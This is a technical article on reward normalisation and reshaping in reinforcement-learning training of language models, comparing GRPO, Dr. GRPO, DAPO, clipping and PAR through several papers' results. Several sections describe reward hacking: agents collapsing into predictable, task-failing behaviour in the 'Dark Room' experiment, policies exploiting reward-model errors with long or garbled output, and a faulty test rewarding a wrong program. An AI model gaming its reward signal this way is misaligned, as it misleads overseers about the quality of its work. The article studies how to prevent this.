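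Any reward with just two values works the same way, so even a small gap between the values can outweigh the KL penalty. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers that the reference model gives equally often, and one scores 0.02 higher. With β = 0.05 and no normalisation, the best policy gives the better answer 60% of the time, which seems sensible for such a small gap. With group normalisation, if the policy gives the better answer with probability $p$, the reward raises that answer's log-odds with strength $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in large groups, whether the gap is 0.02 or 20. The penalty lowers them with strength $\beta\,p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Even at $p = 0.99$, the reward's effect is more than 40 times the penalty's, so the policy ends up giving the better answer practically every time.

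As with running normalisation, dividing the rewards by $s$ has the same effect as keeping the original rewards and multiplying β by $s$, but under GRPO each prompt has its own $s$. A β of 0.05 acts like 0.025 for the group that scored 0, 0, 1 and 1, but like 0.0005 for the group whose scores differed by 0.02. The KL penalty is therefore weakest on the prompts where the choice of answer affects the original reward least.

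### What GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO do with the standard deviation

Two popular variants of GRPO treat the standard deviation differently. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) divides as GRPO does, but discards groups whose standard deviation is zero and samples more prompts to replace them. Both variants make other changes, including DAPO's length penalty. Bay and Yearick (2026) set those aside in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* and compare only how the three methods treat the standard deviation for pass/fail rewards.

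Their main result follows from the advantages above. The passes make up a share $p$ of the group and each has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, so together they contribute $p\sqrt{(1-p)/p} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the standard deviation again. The fails contribute the same amount with the opposite sign. The whole update for one prompt is therefore

$$g = s\,(\text{average gradient of the passes} - \text{average gradient of the fails}),$$

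where each gradient is the direction that makes an answer more likely. Without the division, the factor in front becomes $s^2$. For groups of ten answers:

| Method | 1 pass in 10 | 5 passes in 10 | All pass or all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0 |
| DAPO | 0.30 | 0.50 | discarded and replaced |

GRPO gives the hard prompt 60% of the weight of the evenly split one, and Dr. GRPO gives it 36%. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shifts training towards prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always passes. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that this division raises the share of the gradient coming from these prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%.

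This changes the objective. Dr. GRPO maximises the success rate $p$ itself, while GRPO in large groups maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so raising a prompt's success rate from 10% to 11% counts about 1.7 times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%, and raising it from 1% to 2% counts several times as much. A designer who wants the highest average success rate has no particular reason to want these weights, but one who cares about hard problems might.

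Groups are small in practice, which weakens the effect. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, most groups of eight contain no correct answer and produce no update. The average update is then 54% of what the large-group formula gives, and reaching 95% takes 69 answers per prompt, compared with 11 for a prompt the policy solves half the time. Across Big-Math, 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. DAPO filters out such groups so that they don't take up space in training batches.

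The filter offers little protection with a learned reward, because a continuous score almost never gives two different answers exactly the same value. The group that scored 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.52 has a standard deviation of 0.01, not zero, so DAPO would keep it and magnify its small differences to the same scale as any other group's.

Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of all $G$ answers in a group, while RLOO subtracts the mean of the other $G-1$, so Dr. GRPO's advantage is $(G-1)/G$ times RLOO's. In a group of four the factor is 3/4, and changing the learning rate would compensate for it. So of GRPO's two operations, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, only the division changes what the policy learns when each answer's reward depends on that answer alone.

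### When the small differences are noise

If the rewards in a group are not divided by their standard deviation, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of the expected update for each prompt to that standard deviation multiplied by the typical size of the gradients $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this limit.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why this matters for learned rewards in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They treat each score as the answer's true quality plus an error, so the variance of the scores in a group is roughly the variance of quality plus the variance of the errors. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on every prompt. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 on one prompt, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.51, and dividing by it turns an error of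 0.1 into 0.2. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.02 on another prompt, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.102, and the same error becomes 0.98. Differences in quality account for 96% of the variance in the first group and 4% in the second, but both groups get the same total weight.

The division doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio within each group. The harm comes from the weighting across groups, because prompts where the reward model's scores are almost entirely noise count as much as prompts where its scores distinguish good answers from bad.

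Li and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts, with a learned reward model and eight answers per prompt. They ran both GRPO and their own method, Darling, with and without the division. Darling multiplies each answer's quality score by a measure of how different the answer is from the rest of its group. GPT-4o judged the answers on the two quality benchmarks shown here.

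| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard creative writing | Distinct answers on NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without division | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Darling with division | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Darling without division | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Removing the division improved every score except Darling's for creative writing, which fell by 0.9 points, well within its margin of error. A third pair of runs, which rewarded unusual word sequences instead of unusual meanings, improved on every measure. When Li and colleagues trained on mathematics with exact pass/fail rewards, the division made little difference, as their account of noise predicts.

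This is the most direct evidence for preference training, since the policy learned from a standard Bradley–Terry reward model. It is also fairly thin, because each row comes from a single training run and nobody measured the errors in the reward model's scores. Removing the division also changes the size of the updates and their balance against any KL penalty, which could account for part of the gain. Noise amplification is the most likely explanation, but the experiment doesn't separate it from these other effects.

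### Division can move the optimum

Dividing by a group's standard deviation can also change which policy training settles on, even when the reward has no errors. In a group of two, the size of a win has no effect, so the policy learns to win often instead of earning the most on average. Suppose answer A always earns 0.6, while answer B earns 0.5 nine times in ten and 10 one time in ten. B earns 1.45 on average, so an update without the division favours it. But A wins 90% of its comparisons with B, and with the division each win counts equally, so the policy moves to A.

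Something similar can happen when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group, as with a bonus for differing from them. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) study such rewards in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. Their main theorem is about subtracting the mean. An unusual answer raises the other answers' bonuses as well as its own, which raises the group's mean and so lowers its own advantage. GRPO therefore trains the model to produce answers that beat the others in their group, which is the tournament of the title. In a group of two, both answers get the same bonus, so subtracting the mean cancels it completely.

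In an appendix, they add the division and train Qwen3.5-9B to choose between four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, with a bonus equal to the share of the other answers in the group that differed from the model's own. The model answered with a single letter, so they could read its probabilities directly. The table shows how often the policy chooses the best option once training has settled.

| Answers per group | Without division (theory) | With division (theory) | With division (trained model) |
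|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.5% | 68.6% | 69.5% |
| 6 | 81.3% | 81.4% | not run |
| 8 | 79.2% | 71.3% | 71.7% |

The division moves the final policy by as much as 19 percentage points, and the amount varies irregularly with group size. On this task, it brought GRPO closer to the policy that earns the most total reward, which by Gao and colleagues' formula chooses the best option 54% of the time. On another task, matching the spread of opinion in national surveys, the division made the error slightly worse (0.207 against 0.181 with groups of four). The experiment is good evidence that the division changes the optimum in ways that are hard to predict, but it doesn't show that the change is always for the worse.

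### The "Dark Room" experiment

The most dramatic failure comes from training agents rather than training on human preferences. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. An attempt lasts up to 50 steps and earns 10 points for success and 0 for failure, with a 0.1-point penalty for an invalid action. GRPO compares four attempts at the same task.

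Success is rare early on, so Wang added a small reward at each step. Before acting, the agent predicts a few features of what it will observe next, such as its location, and a rule scores the prediction between 0 and 1. Write $\Phi_t$ for the score at step $t$. The extra reward is the improvement since the previous step, multiplied by a coefficient λ of 0.1:

$$r_t = \lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}).$$

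Rewards that guide an agent towards its goal in this way are called shaping rewards. This one looks harmless because the intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are summed. If the prediction scores are 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the rewards are +0.06, −0.03 and +0.04, which sum to 0.07, or 0.1 times the difference between the last score and the first. Over a whole episode, the shaping reward can add or remove at most 0.1 points, compared with 10 for completing the task.

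The 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose to 34% by step 25 of training, began to fall around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. Meanwhile, its predictions became perfect. Wang replayed a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter policy and found that it visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. It took fewer invalid actions than the healthy policy but completed no tasks. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why agents that try to minimise surprise don't just sit in a dark room, where everything is predictable.

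The limit of 0.1 failed to protect the policy because the software normalises over individual steps rather than episode totals. It computes the mean and standard deviation from all the steps of all four attempts, up to 200 values. The sum that stays within 0.1 is therefore not used in the calculation, and the step rewards that are used keep varying for as long as the agent moves through varied surroundings. Pooling the steps also permits much larger advantages. By Wang's formula, the maximum is 1.5 with four values and about 14 with 200. The advantages that Wang measured reached 5 to 9 in either direction, which only the pooled calculation could produce.

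In a group where all four attempts fail, the task reward contributes no differences. If the charges for invalid actions vary little, nearly all the remaining variation comes from the shaping reward, and the coefficient cancels:

$$\frac{\lambda(\Delta_i - \bar\Delta)}{\lambda\, s_\Delta} = \frac{\Delta_i - \bar\Delta}{s_\Delta},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in prediction score at one step, $\bar\Delta$ is the average over the pool and $s_\Delta$ is the standard deviation. The policy then gets a full-strength push towards being predictable. Predictable behaviour completes fewer tasks, so more groups consist entirely of failures, until all of them do.

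Wang tested the cancellation by varying λ over a tenfold range:

| Coefficient λ | Largest advantages | Success late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±7.3 | 1% |
| 0.03 | ±9.1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | ±7.2 | 1% |

The sweep on its own does not prove that the shaping reward was to blame. If the invalid-action charge had dominated the groups instead, λ would have made no difference either. But the runs without a shaping reward had the same charge and the same normalisation, and they never collapsed. Wang also removed the suspected causes one at a time, with the 4-billion-parameter model:

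| Training | Success late in training | Success in a final test of 140 games |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no shaping reward | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| GRPO with shaping reward | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| With shaping reward, dropping groups where every attempt fails | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| With shaping reward, no division | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No shaping reward, no division | 52.6% | 57.9% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse. Dropping the all-failure groups, much as DAPO does, also prevented it, but performance stayed a little below that of the unshaped run. The last two rows suggest that the shaping reward did not help even when it did no damage.

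Runs with larger groups, of 8 and 16 attempts, also collapsed. Wang could not revive a policy once it had collapsed. With the division switched off, 50 further training steps produced no successes in validation. Gradually reducing λ to zero worked only when the reduction finished before the decline began. Normalising the shaping reward separately from the task reward avoided the collapse, but success was still lower than in the unshaped run.

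Another run replaced the prediction scores with random numbers of the same variance. Success fell to 23%, about half the normal rate, so amplified noise was enough to do serious damage. But the policy never got stuck failing. Those collapses occurred with a signal that the policy could learn to control.

Comparing algorithms gives further evidence about the division. With the same shaping reward, GiGPO, which adds smaller groups and keeps the division within them, also collapsed. Training did not collapse with PPO, RLOO, or REINFORCE++, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The effect also appeared in WebShop, a simulated online shop with scores between 0 and 1. There, the shaping reward cut success from 60% to 1%, and removing the division restored it to 59%.

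This is a single-author preprint that uses one family of models and one design of shaping reward, and most of the comparisons rest on a single run. The collapse is much better established than the exact percentages, because it happened in eleven runs with different settings and disappeared when Wang changed only the division.

Preference training normally gives one score to a whole answer, so it has no individual steps to pool. The scale of the reward still cancels, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within the group. If four answers are equally good and two of them earn a formatting bonus of 0.01, GRPO gives those two an advantage of +1. Choosing a smaller coefficient for the bonus would not reduce their advantage on that prompt.

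### The case for dividing

Developers still have good reasons to normalise. As with whitening, a team can switch to a reward model with a different scale and keep the same learning rate. The advantages also stay about the same size as the policy improves and its rewards become more similar. Without the division, a few prompts with widely spread scores can dominate a batch.

The division also helps with hard problems. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts, representing each by a single adjustable success rate. GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. The simulation leaves out everything that prompts have in common in a real language model, but the mechanism is plausible, since a rare success is often the most informative answer in a batch. Wang cites a theoretical defence by Ge and colleagues, in which the division acts as an adaptive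 step size and provably speeds up convergence. Wang accepts this defence for cases where the differences within a group reflect performance on the task.

All these arguments are strongest when the rewards are exact. In Li and colleagues' mathematics runs, the division did no visible harm. In the agent experiments without any shaping reward, however, removing the division raised final success from 42.9% to 57.9%, although this compares only two runs, and their validation scores late in training differed by only 3 points. Outcomes can also be random even when the check is exact. Wang cites Bereket and Leskovec, who found that GRPO makes models overconfident when outcomes are random and that removing the division fixes this.

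Checker errors do the most damage when nearly all the answers in a group get the same reward. If all eight programs in a group are wrong and a faulty test passes just one, that program gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible for a group of that size.

A developer who wants a standard unit without these side effects can subtract each group's own mean but divide by one standard deviation for the whole batch. For the two prompts at the start of this section, the differences from the group means are ±0.01 and ±0.5, and their combined standard deviation is 0.354. The advantages become ±0.03 for the trivial difference and ±1.41 for the decisive one. Multiplying every reward by ten still leaves the advantages unchanged, but those for the decisive difference are now fifty times as large as those for the trivial one.

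## Caps and curves that limit very high rewards

Normalisation puts rewards on a standard scale without changing which answers score highest, and a learned reward model's highest scores are its least reliable. Many developers therefore reshape the reward so that a very high score counts for little more than a fairly high one. Some cap the scores, while others pass them through a curve that flattens out at high values.

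### Why very high scores mislead

High scores are partly due to luck. Suppose each score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Quality then accounts for 80% of the variance in the scores. Answers that score 1 point above the mean are, on average, 0.8 points above it in quality, so their scores overstate their quality by 0.2 points. For answers that score 5 points above the mean, the average overstatement is 1 point. Optimising for high scores therefore selects for positive errors as well as quality.

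In this simple model, true quality still rises whenever the score does. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as the policy changes, which they usually do. If longer answers were nearly always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and a policy can then raise its score by writing far longer answers than any in the data. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that hacking worsens as the policy drifts away from the reward model's training data. A KL penalty slows this drift but does not correct the scores.

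### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality rises and then falls during optimisation against a reward model. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

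They used two methods of optimisation. One was PPO without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which an unchanged policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score, measured from its starting value, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_o d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_o \log d).$$

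The coefficient α describes the early improvement, and $\beta_o$ (unrelated to the penalty coefficient β) describes how strongly the proxy's errors lower the curve. Each method has its own values for both coefficients.

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta_o$. With α = 1 and $\beta_o$ = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1 point when $d = 2$, a divergence of 4. Reaching that point takes about 150 samples. The gain falls back to zero at twice that distance, which would take about 24 million samples to reach. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta_o - 1}$ and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance.

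Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta_o$, so their policies could improve for longer. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. In these runs a KL penalty worked like early stopping, changing how far the policy moved but not its gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

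These were GPT-3 models, and the curve compares one reward model with another, so it leaves out any mismatch between the gold model and people. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the exercise with newer models and asked how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the gain in true reward is at most roughly

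$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, $s$ the standard deviation of true quality and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes $\log(pM)$, moving further cannot raise this limit and may only exploit the proxy's errors.

Because of the logarithm, extra data helps little. Raising the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and a 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve based on $\log M$ fit almost equally well, at 99.0%, though the square root's advantage was clearer with larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues picked or reweighted sampled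 answers rather than training a policy, so whether the law holds for PPO remains open.

### Heavy-tailed errors

How much protection the KL penalty gives depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{ax}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0,$$

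which means that the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A normal distribution is light-tailed, because the same chance shrinks much faster.

A policy could copy the reference model almost all the time but, with probability $1/t$, give an answer whose proxy reward exceeds $t$. This raises the average reward by about 1 point or more, however large $t$ is. If the reference model gives such answers with probability $q(t)$, the KL divergence is approximately $\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{1/t}{q(t)}$. The table compares a heavy tail with an exponential one, which counts as light.

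| Threshold $t$ | Share of extreme answers | Divergence if $q = t^{-3}$ | Divergence if $q = e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.014 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward has a heavy tail, some policies can reach any average reward, however high, with a divergence from the reference model as close to zero as you like. If the true value is light-tailed, these policies are no better than the reference model, because nearly all their answers are the same as that model's. Increasing β, the weight on the divergence penalty, doesn't rule them out.

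The theoretical results are much more favorable for light-tailed errors. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without limit as β falls to zero. Independence is a strong condition, though. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of quality, but only middling answers have any error. The highest scores then all go to middling answers, so selecting for high scores yields no improvement.

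The evidence suggests that real reward models have light-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues tested two open models, one based on Pythia-1.4B and the other Starling-7B-alpha. Scores for ordinary chat answers were close to normally distributed, although Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token strings that Starling would overrate. Using the best string 1% of the time would raise the average reward by 0.026 points at a divergence of 13.4, a very small gain for such a large divergence. A stronger search might find higher-scoring strings.

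So the decline that Gao and colleagues measured probably comes from errors that depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues reconcile the two results the same way. The heavy-tail theorem is more useful as a warning about untested rewards.

Limiting the reward for each answer removes the heavy-tail problem. If no answer can score more than 10 points above the average, raising the average by 1 point requires changing at least a tenth of the answers, which increases the KL penalty. Limiting only the *average* reward makes the problem worse, because a few extreme answers can bring the average close to its limit and leave the policy no incentive to improve the rest.

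### How each transformation treats a high score

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists bounded rewards with diminishing returns among the standard remedies for hacking. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare several of them and propose another, Preference As Reward (PAR). In the table, $r$ is the raw score, μ and $s$ are its running mean and standard deviation, and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt.

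| Transformation | Reward used in training | Slope at high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | $r$, limited to the range $\mu - s$ to $\mu + s$ | 0 above $\mu + s$ |
| Ceiling | $\min(r, c)$ | 0 above $c$ |
| Min–max | $\dfrac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$ | $\dfrac{1}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$, as everywhere |
| Mean and standard deviation | $\dfrac{r - \mu}{s}$ | $1/s$, as everywhere |
| PAR | $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ | approaches 0 gradually |

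PPO never differentiates the reward. The curve's slope matters because it determines how much a difference in raw score changes the reward, and therefore the advantage.

A fixed ceiling of 5 gives answers scoring 6 and 9 the same reward. Clipping at $\mu + s$, the running mean plus one standard deviation, also gives equal reward to all scores above the limit within a batch, but the limit rises with the policy's average score. If the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, the limit is 3. Once the policy averages 6, the limit is about 7, so the policy can keep raising its scores.

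Min–max scaling keeps rewards between 0 and 1, at least until an answer sets a new record, but it does not flatten the curve at high rewards. If raw rewards span 10 points, each extra point adds 0.1 to the scaled reward anywhere in that range. As the policy sets new records, the range widens and each point adds less. Dividing by the standard deviation neither limits rewards nor flattens the curve.

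PAR uses the sigmoid from the Bradley–Terry model, so the reward is the predicted probability that a judge prefers the new answer to the reference answer. With several reference answers, the reward is the average of these probabilities. With one reference answer and a reward of $P$, the slope is $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 when the two answers have equal scores, 0.10 when the new answer leads by 2 points, 0.018 when it leads by 4 and 0.002 when it leads by 6.

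The limit also protects against unlikely strings with very high scores. In the earlier example, the reference model's odds of giving a garbled string were one in a million. If the reward model overrates that string by 10 points instead of 1, the best policy for the raw score at β = 0.1 gives it practically every time. Under PAR, an ordinary answer that scores the same as the reference answer gets a reward of 0.50 and the string gets almost 1.00, so the best policy gives the string 0.015% of the time. This protection weakens quickly with a lighter penalty. At β = 0.005, the setting in Fu and colleagues' experiments, half a point of reward multiplies the odds by $e^{100}$, so a string stays rare only if its odds under the reference model are far below $e^{-100}$.

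### The PAR experiments

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, on two preference datasets: UltraFeedback-Binarized (about 33,000 examples after filtering) and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF (about 43,000). They first trained the model to imitate the preferred answers, then trained a reward model that ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. They ran PPO for one pass through the prompts and used DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, to compare the PPO-trained model's answers with the imitation model's. The table gives the length-adjusted UltraFeedback results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the imitation model scores 50% by definition.

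| Training | Win rate after one pass | Win rate of the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated PPO | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipping | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 69.9% |
| Log-sigmoid reward | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Average of five reward models (WARM) | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Min–max | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

By the end of the pass, untreated PPO had badly degraded the model. When it was asked for an outline of slides on chip design in aerospace, its output included "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "captivating cosmic threads". Its answers were more than twice as long as the imitation model's. Two methods that change the reward model's training, one by separating length from quality and the other by penalising large scores in the loss, also ended at 0%.

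PAR had the best result after one pass, but its lead over min–max was 3.8 percentage points, or 4.4 without the length adjustment, which is less than the 5-point lead over every competitor claimed in the paper's abstract. The right-hand column matters more because it compares the runs at the checkpoints where each had its highest win rate on Fu and colleagues' own test set. The methods are about equal there. PAR's selected checkpoint did slightly worse than its final one, so differences of a point or two are probably noise. A team that could stop training at the peak would therefore gain nothing from PAR.

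PAR's advantage is that it leaves more time to stop training before the policy gets worse. Evaluating checkpoints takes time, and a team may not notice the decline straight away, so a policy that stays good for longer is easier to train. When Fu and colleagues continued the three best methods for a second pass, min–max and WARM deteriorated but PAR held up. On HH-RLHF, PAR also kept a high win rate throughout its single pass. Fu and colleagues accept that hacking would probably appear with enough training.

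In the UltraFeedback runs, hacking began when the average proxy reward reached about 6 with untreated PPO, clipping, standardisation and the log-sigmoid reward. Policies trained with min–max and PAR never reached that score. The reward model's scores vary continuously around 6, and their zero and unit are arbitrary. Another team could not use 6 as a safe ceiling, because it only marks where the policies in these runs had begun producing answers that this reward model scored inaccurately.

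Comparing a response's reward with the reference answer's at least removes the arbitrary zero. Across the reshaping methods, the reward model's predicted preference over the reference answers agreed fairly well with DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 0.8, but beyond that, actual win rates fell suddenly. A preference of 0.8 corresponds to a reward lead of only 1.4 points, where PAR's slope is still 64% of its maximum. PAR therefore weakens the incentive to increase the reward further, but much of that incentive remains well past the point where the scores stop being reliable.

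### Why PAR helped

Fu and colleagues argue for a limit on the reward and for a curve that is steepest at the start of training. In their tests, lowering a simple ceiling on the reward reduced hacking. They also compared sigmoid-like functions with and without subtracting the reference score. The versions that subtracted it won more often, because a policy starts out about as good as the reference answers, so training begins where the curve is steepest. Without the subtraction, if a new policy's raw scores were around 4, the sigmoid's slope would be only 0.018 and learning would be slow from the beginning. One reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten.

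A shifted sigmoid reward that was flat at first, then rose and levelled off abruptly, produced lower win rates early on and reward hacking later. Limiting the reward is therefore not enough on its own to prevent hacking, although this result comes from a single model and dataset.

Part of PAR's benefit may come from a relatively heavier KL penalty. Fu and colleagues list the same penalty coefficient, β = 0.005, for all the methods. Relative to the raw score, min–max scaling with a range of 10 points makes that penalty 10 times heavier, and PAR makes it 4 times heavier at the start and 57 times heavier at a lead of 4 points. In a separate test with the ordinary reward, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced hacking. The experiments don't separate the effect of the curve's shape from the effect of the heavier penalty, which would require tuning β for each method.

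The critic is another likely factor, since very large rewards destabilise its squared-error loss. That loss was much steadier with PAR. When Fu and colleagues used GRPO, which has no critic, they found no reward hacking even with the untreated reward. The win rate fell slightly late in training, but the proxy reward fell with it. They attribute this result to the absence of a critic, though the GRPO policy may also have moved less far from its starting point. Either way, the collapse occurred under PPO with these settings, and the same reward model does not cause it under every algorithm.

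Linear transformations such as min–max had no effect in the GRPO runs, as expected, because group normalisation cancels them out. PAR did slightly better than the raw score late in training, but GRPO also undoes much of PAR's flattening. For example, if four answers lead the reference by 6, 7, 8 and 9 points, PAR gives them rewards between 0.9975 and 0.9999, and group normalisation stretches these into advantages of −1.65, +0.05, +0.68 and +0.91. The update is full-sized again, although the spacing between the answers has changed. A developer who wants high scores to matter less under GRPO would also have to stop dividing by each group's standard deviation.

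The paper's two theorems add little to this. One limits the variance of the total reward to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where γ is the discount on later rewards, but the experiments set γ to 1, which makes the limit infinite. The other proves that the sigmoid gives the least noisy gradient among rewards whose average equals the sigmoid, so using a judge's predicted probability is less noisy than drawing a random verdict with that probability. This theorem doesn't show that a sigmoid is better than other curves.

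### The cost of flattening

A flat reward cannot separate good answers from excellent ones. Suppose the reward model correctly scores one answer one point higher than another. The table shows how PAR treats that difference at different reward levels, for two answers that the reference model gives equally often, with β = 0.05.

| Leads over the reference answer | Difference in PAR reward | Best policy's share for the better answer |
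|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.231 | 99% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.072 | 81% |
| 4 and 5 | 0.011 | 56% |
| 6 and 7 | 0.002 | 51% |

With the raw scores, the best policy would choose the better answer almost every time in all four rows. When both answers score above a hard ceiling, they get the same reward, so the policy keeps the reference model's preference between them. Flattening also reduces the variance in reward among good answers, and Razin and colleagues used their squeezed reward model to show how slowly a policy learns from scores that are close together.

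The sigmoid is as flat at the bottom as at the top. Answers 6 and 7 points worse than the reference differ by only 0.002 in reward, so PAR gives a bad answer and a disastrous one almost the same reward. The log-sigmoid reward keeps most of the one-point difference. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If its designers clip the reward, the agent has no incentive to account for the size of a huge gain or a ruinous loss, which is most of what an investor wants it to account for. Clipping does less harm when the designers never valued the size of the score, as with Atari games, where researchers routinely clip each change in the score to between −1 and 1.

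A developer can move the steep part of PAR's curve by choosing better reference answers. If the new reference scores 4 points higher, answers that used to score 4 and 5 points above the reference now score 0 and 1 point above it, and the difference between their PAR rewards is 0.231 again. This makes sense only if the reward model can score answers of that quality accurately, perhaps after training on new comparisons between them.

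### Curves that adapt to the prompt

PAR applies the same curve to every prompt, apart from shifting it to the reference score. A reward can also adapt to each prompt's difficulty. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) derive such transformations for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. They are concerned that ordinary training improves a model's first attempt mostly by concentrating on solutions it already knows, so it may solve fewer problems when given many attempts.

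They therefore start from the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, known as pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, this is $1-(1-p)^k$, and its slope is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. They prove that maximising pass@k with a KL penalty leads to the same best policy as ordinary training with the success reward on each prompt multiplied by

$$k\,(1-p^*)^{k-1},$$

where $p^*$ is the success rate of that best policy. A developer can work out $p^*$ before training from the reference model's success rate. With β = 0.5, the result for an easy and a hard prompt is:

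| Reference model's success rate | Best policy, $k=1$ | Best policy, $k=4$ | Reward multiplier, $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 34% | 1.14 |
| 50% | 88% | 61% | 0.23 |

The reward for success therefore shrinks on prompts the model already handles and grows slightly on the hard prompt. GRPO's group normalisation would cancel a multiplier shared by every answer to a prompt, so this version suits algorithms that keep the reward's scale.

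For rewards with many values, such as the share of tests that a program passes, the aim becomes the expected best score among $k$ attempts. The transformed reward then has a slope of $kF^{k-1}$, where $F$ is the share of the best policy's answers that score no higher. With $k = 4$, the slope is 0.5 at the median and 2.9 at the 90th percentile. An extra point therefore adds more reward near the top, which is the reverse of PAR. A practical version first replaces each score with the share of stored reference answers that it equals or beats. That reward also steepens towards the top, but it is capped, because any answer that beats every stored one gets the maximum reward.

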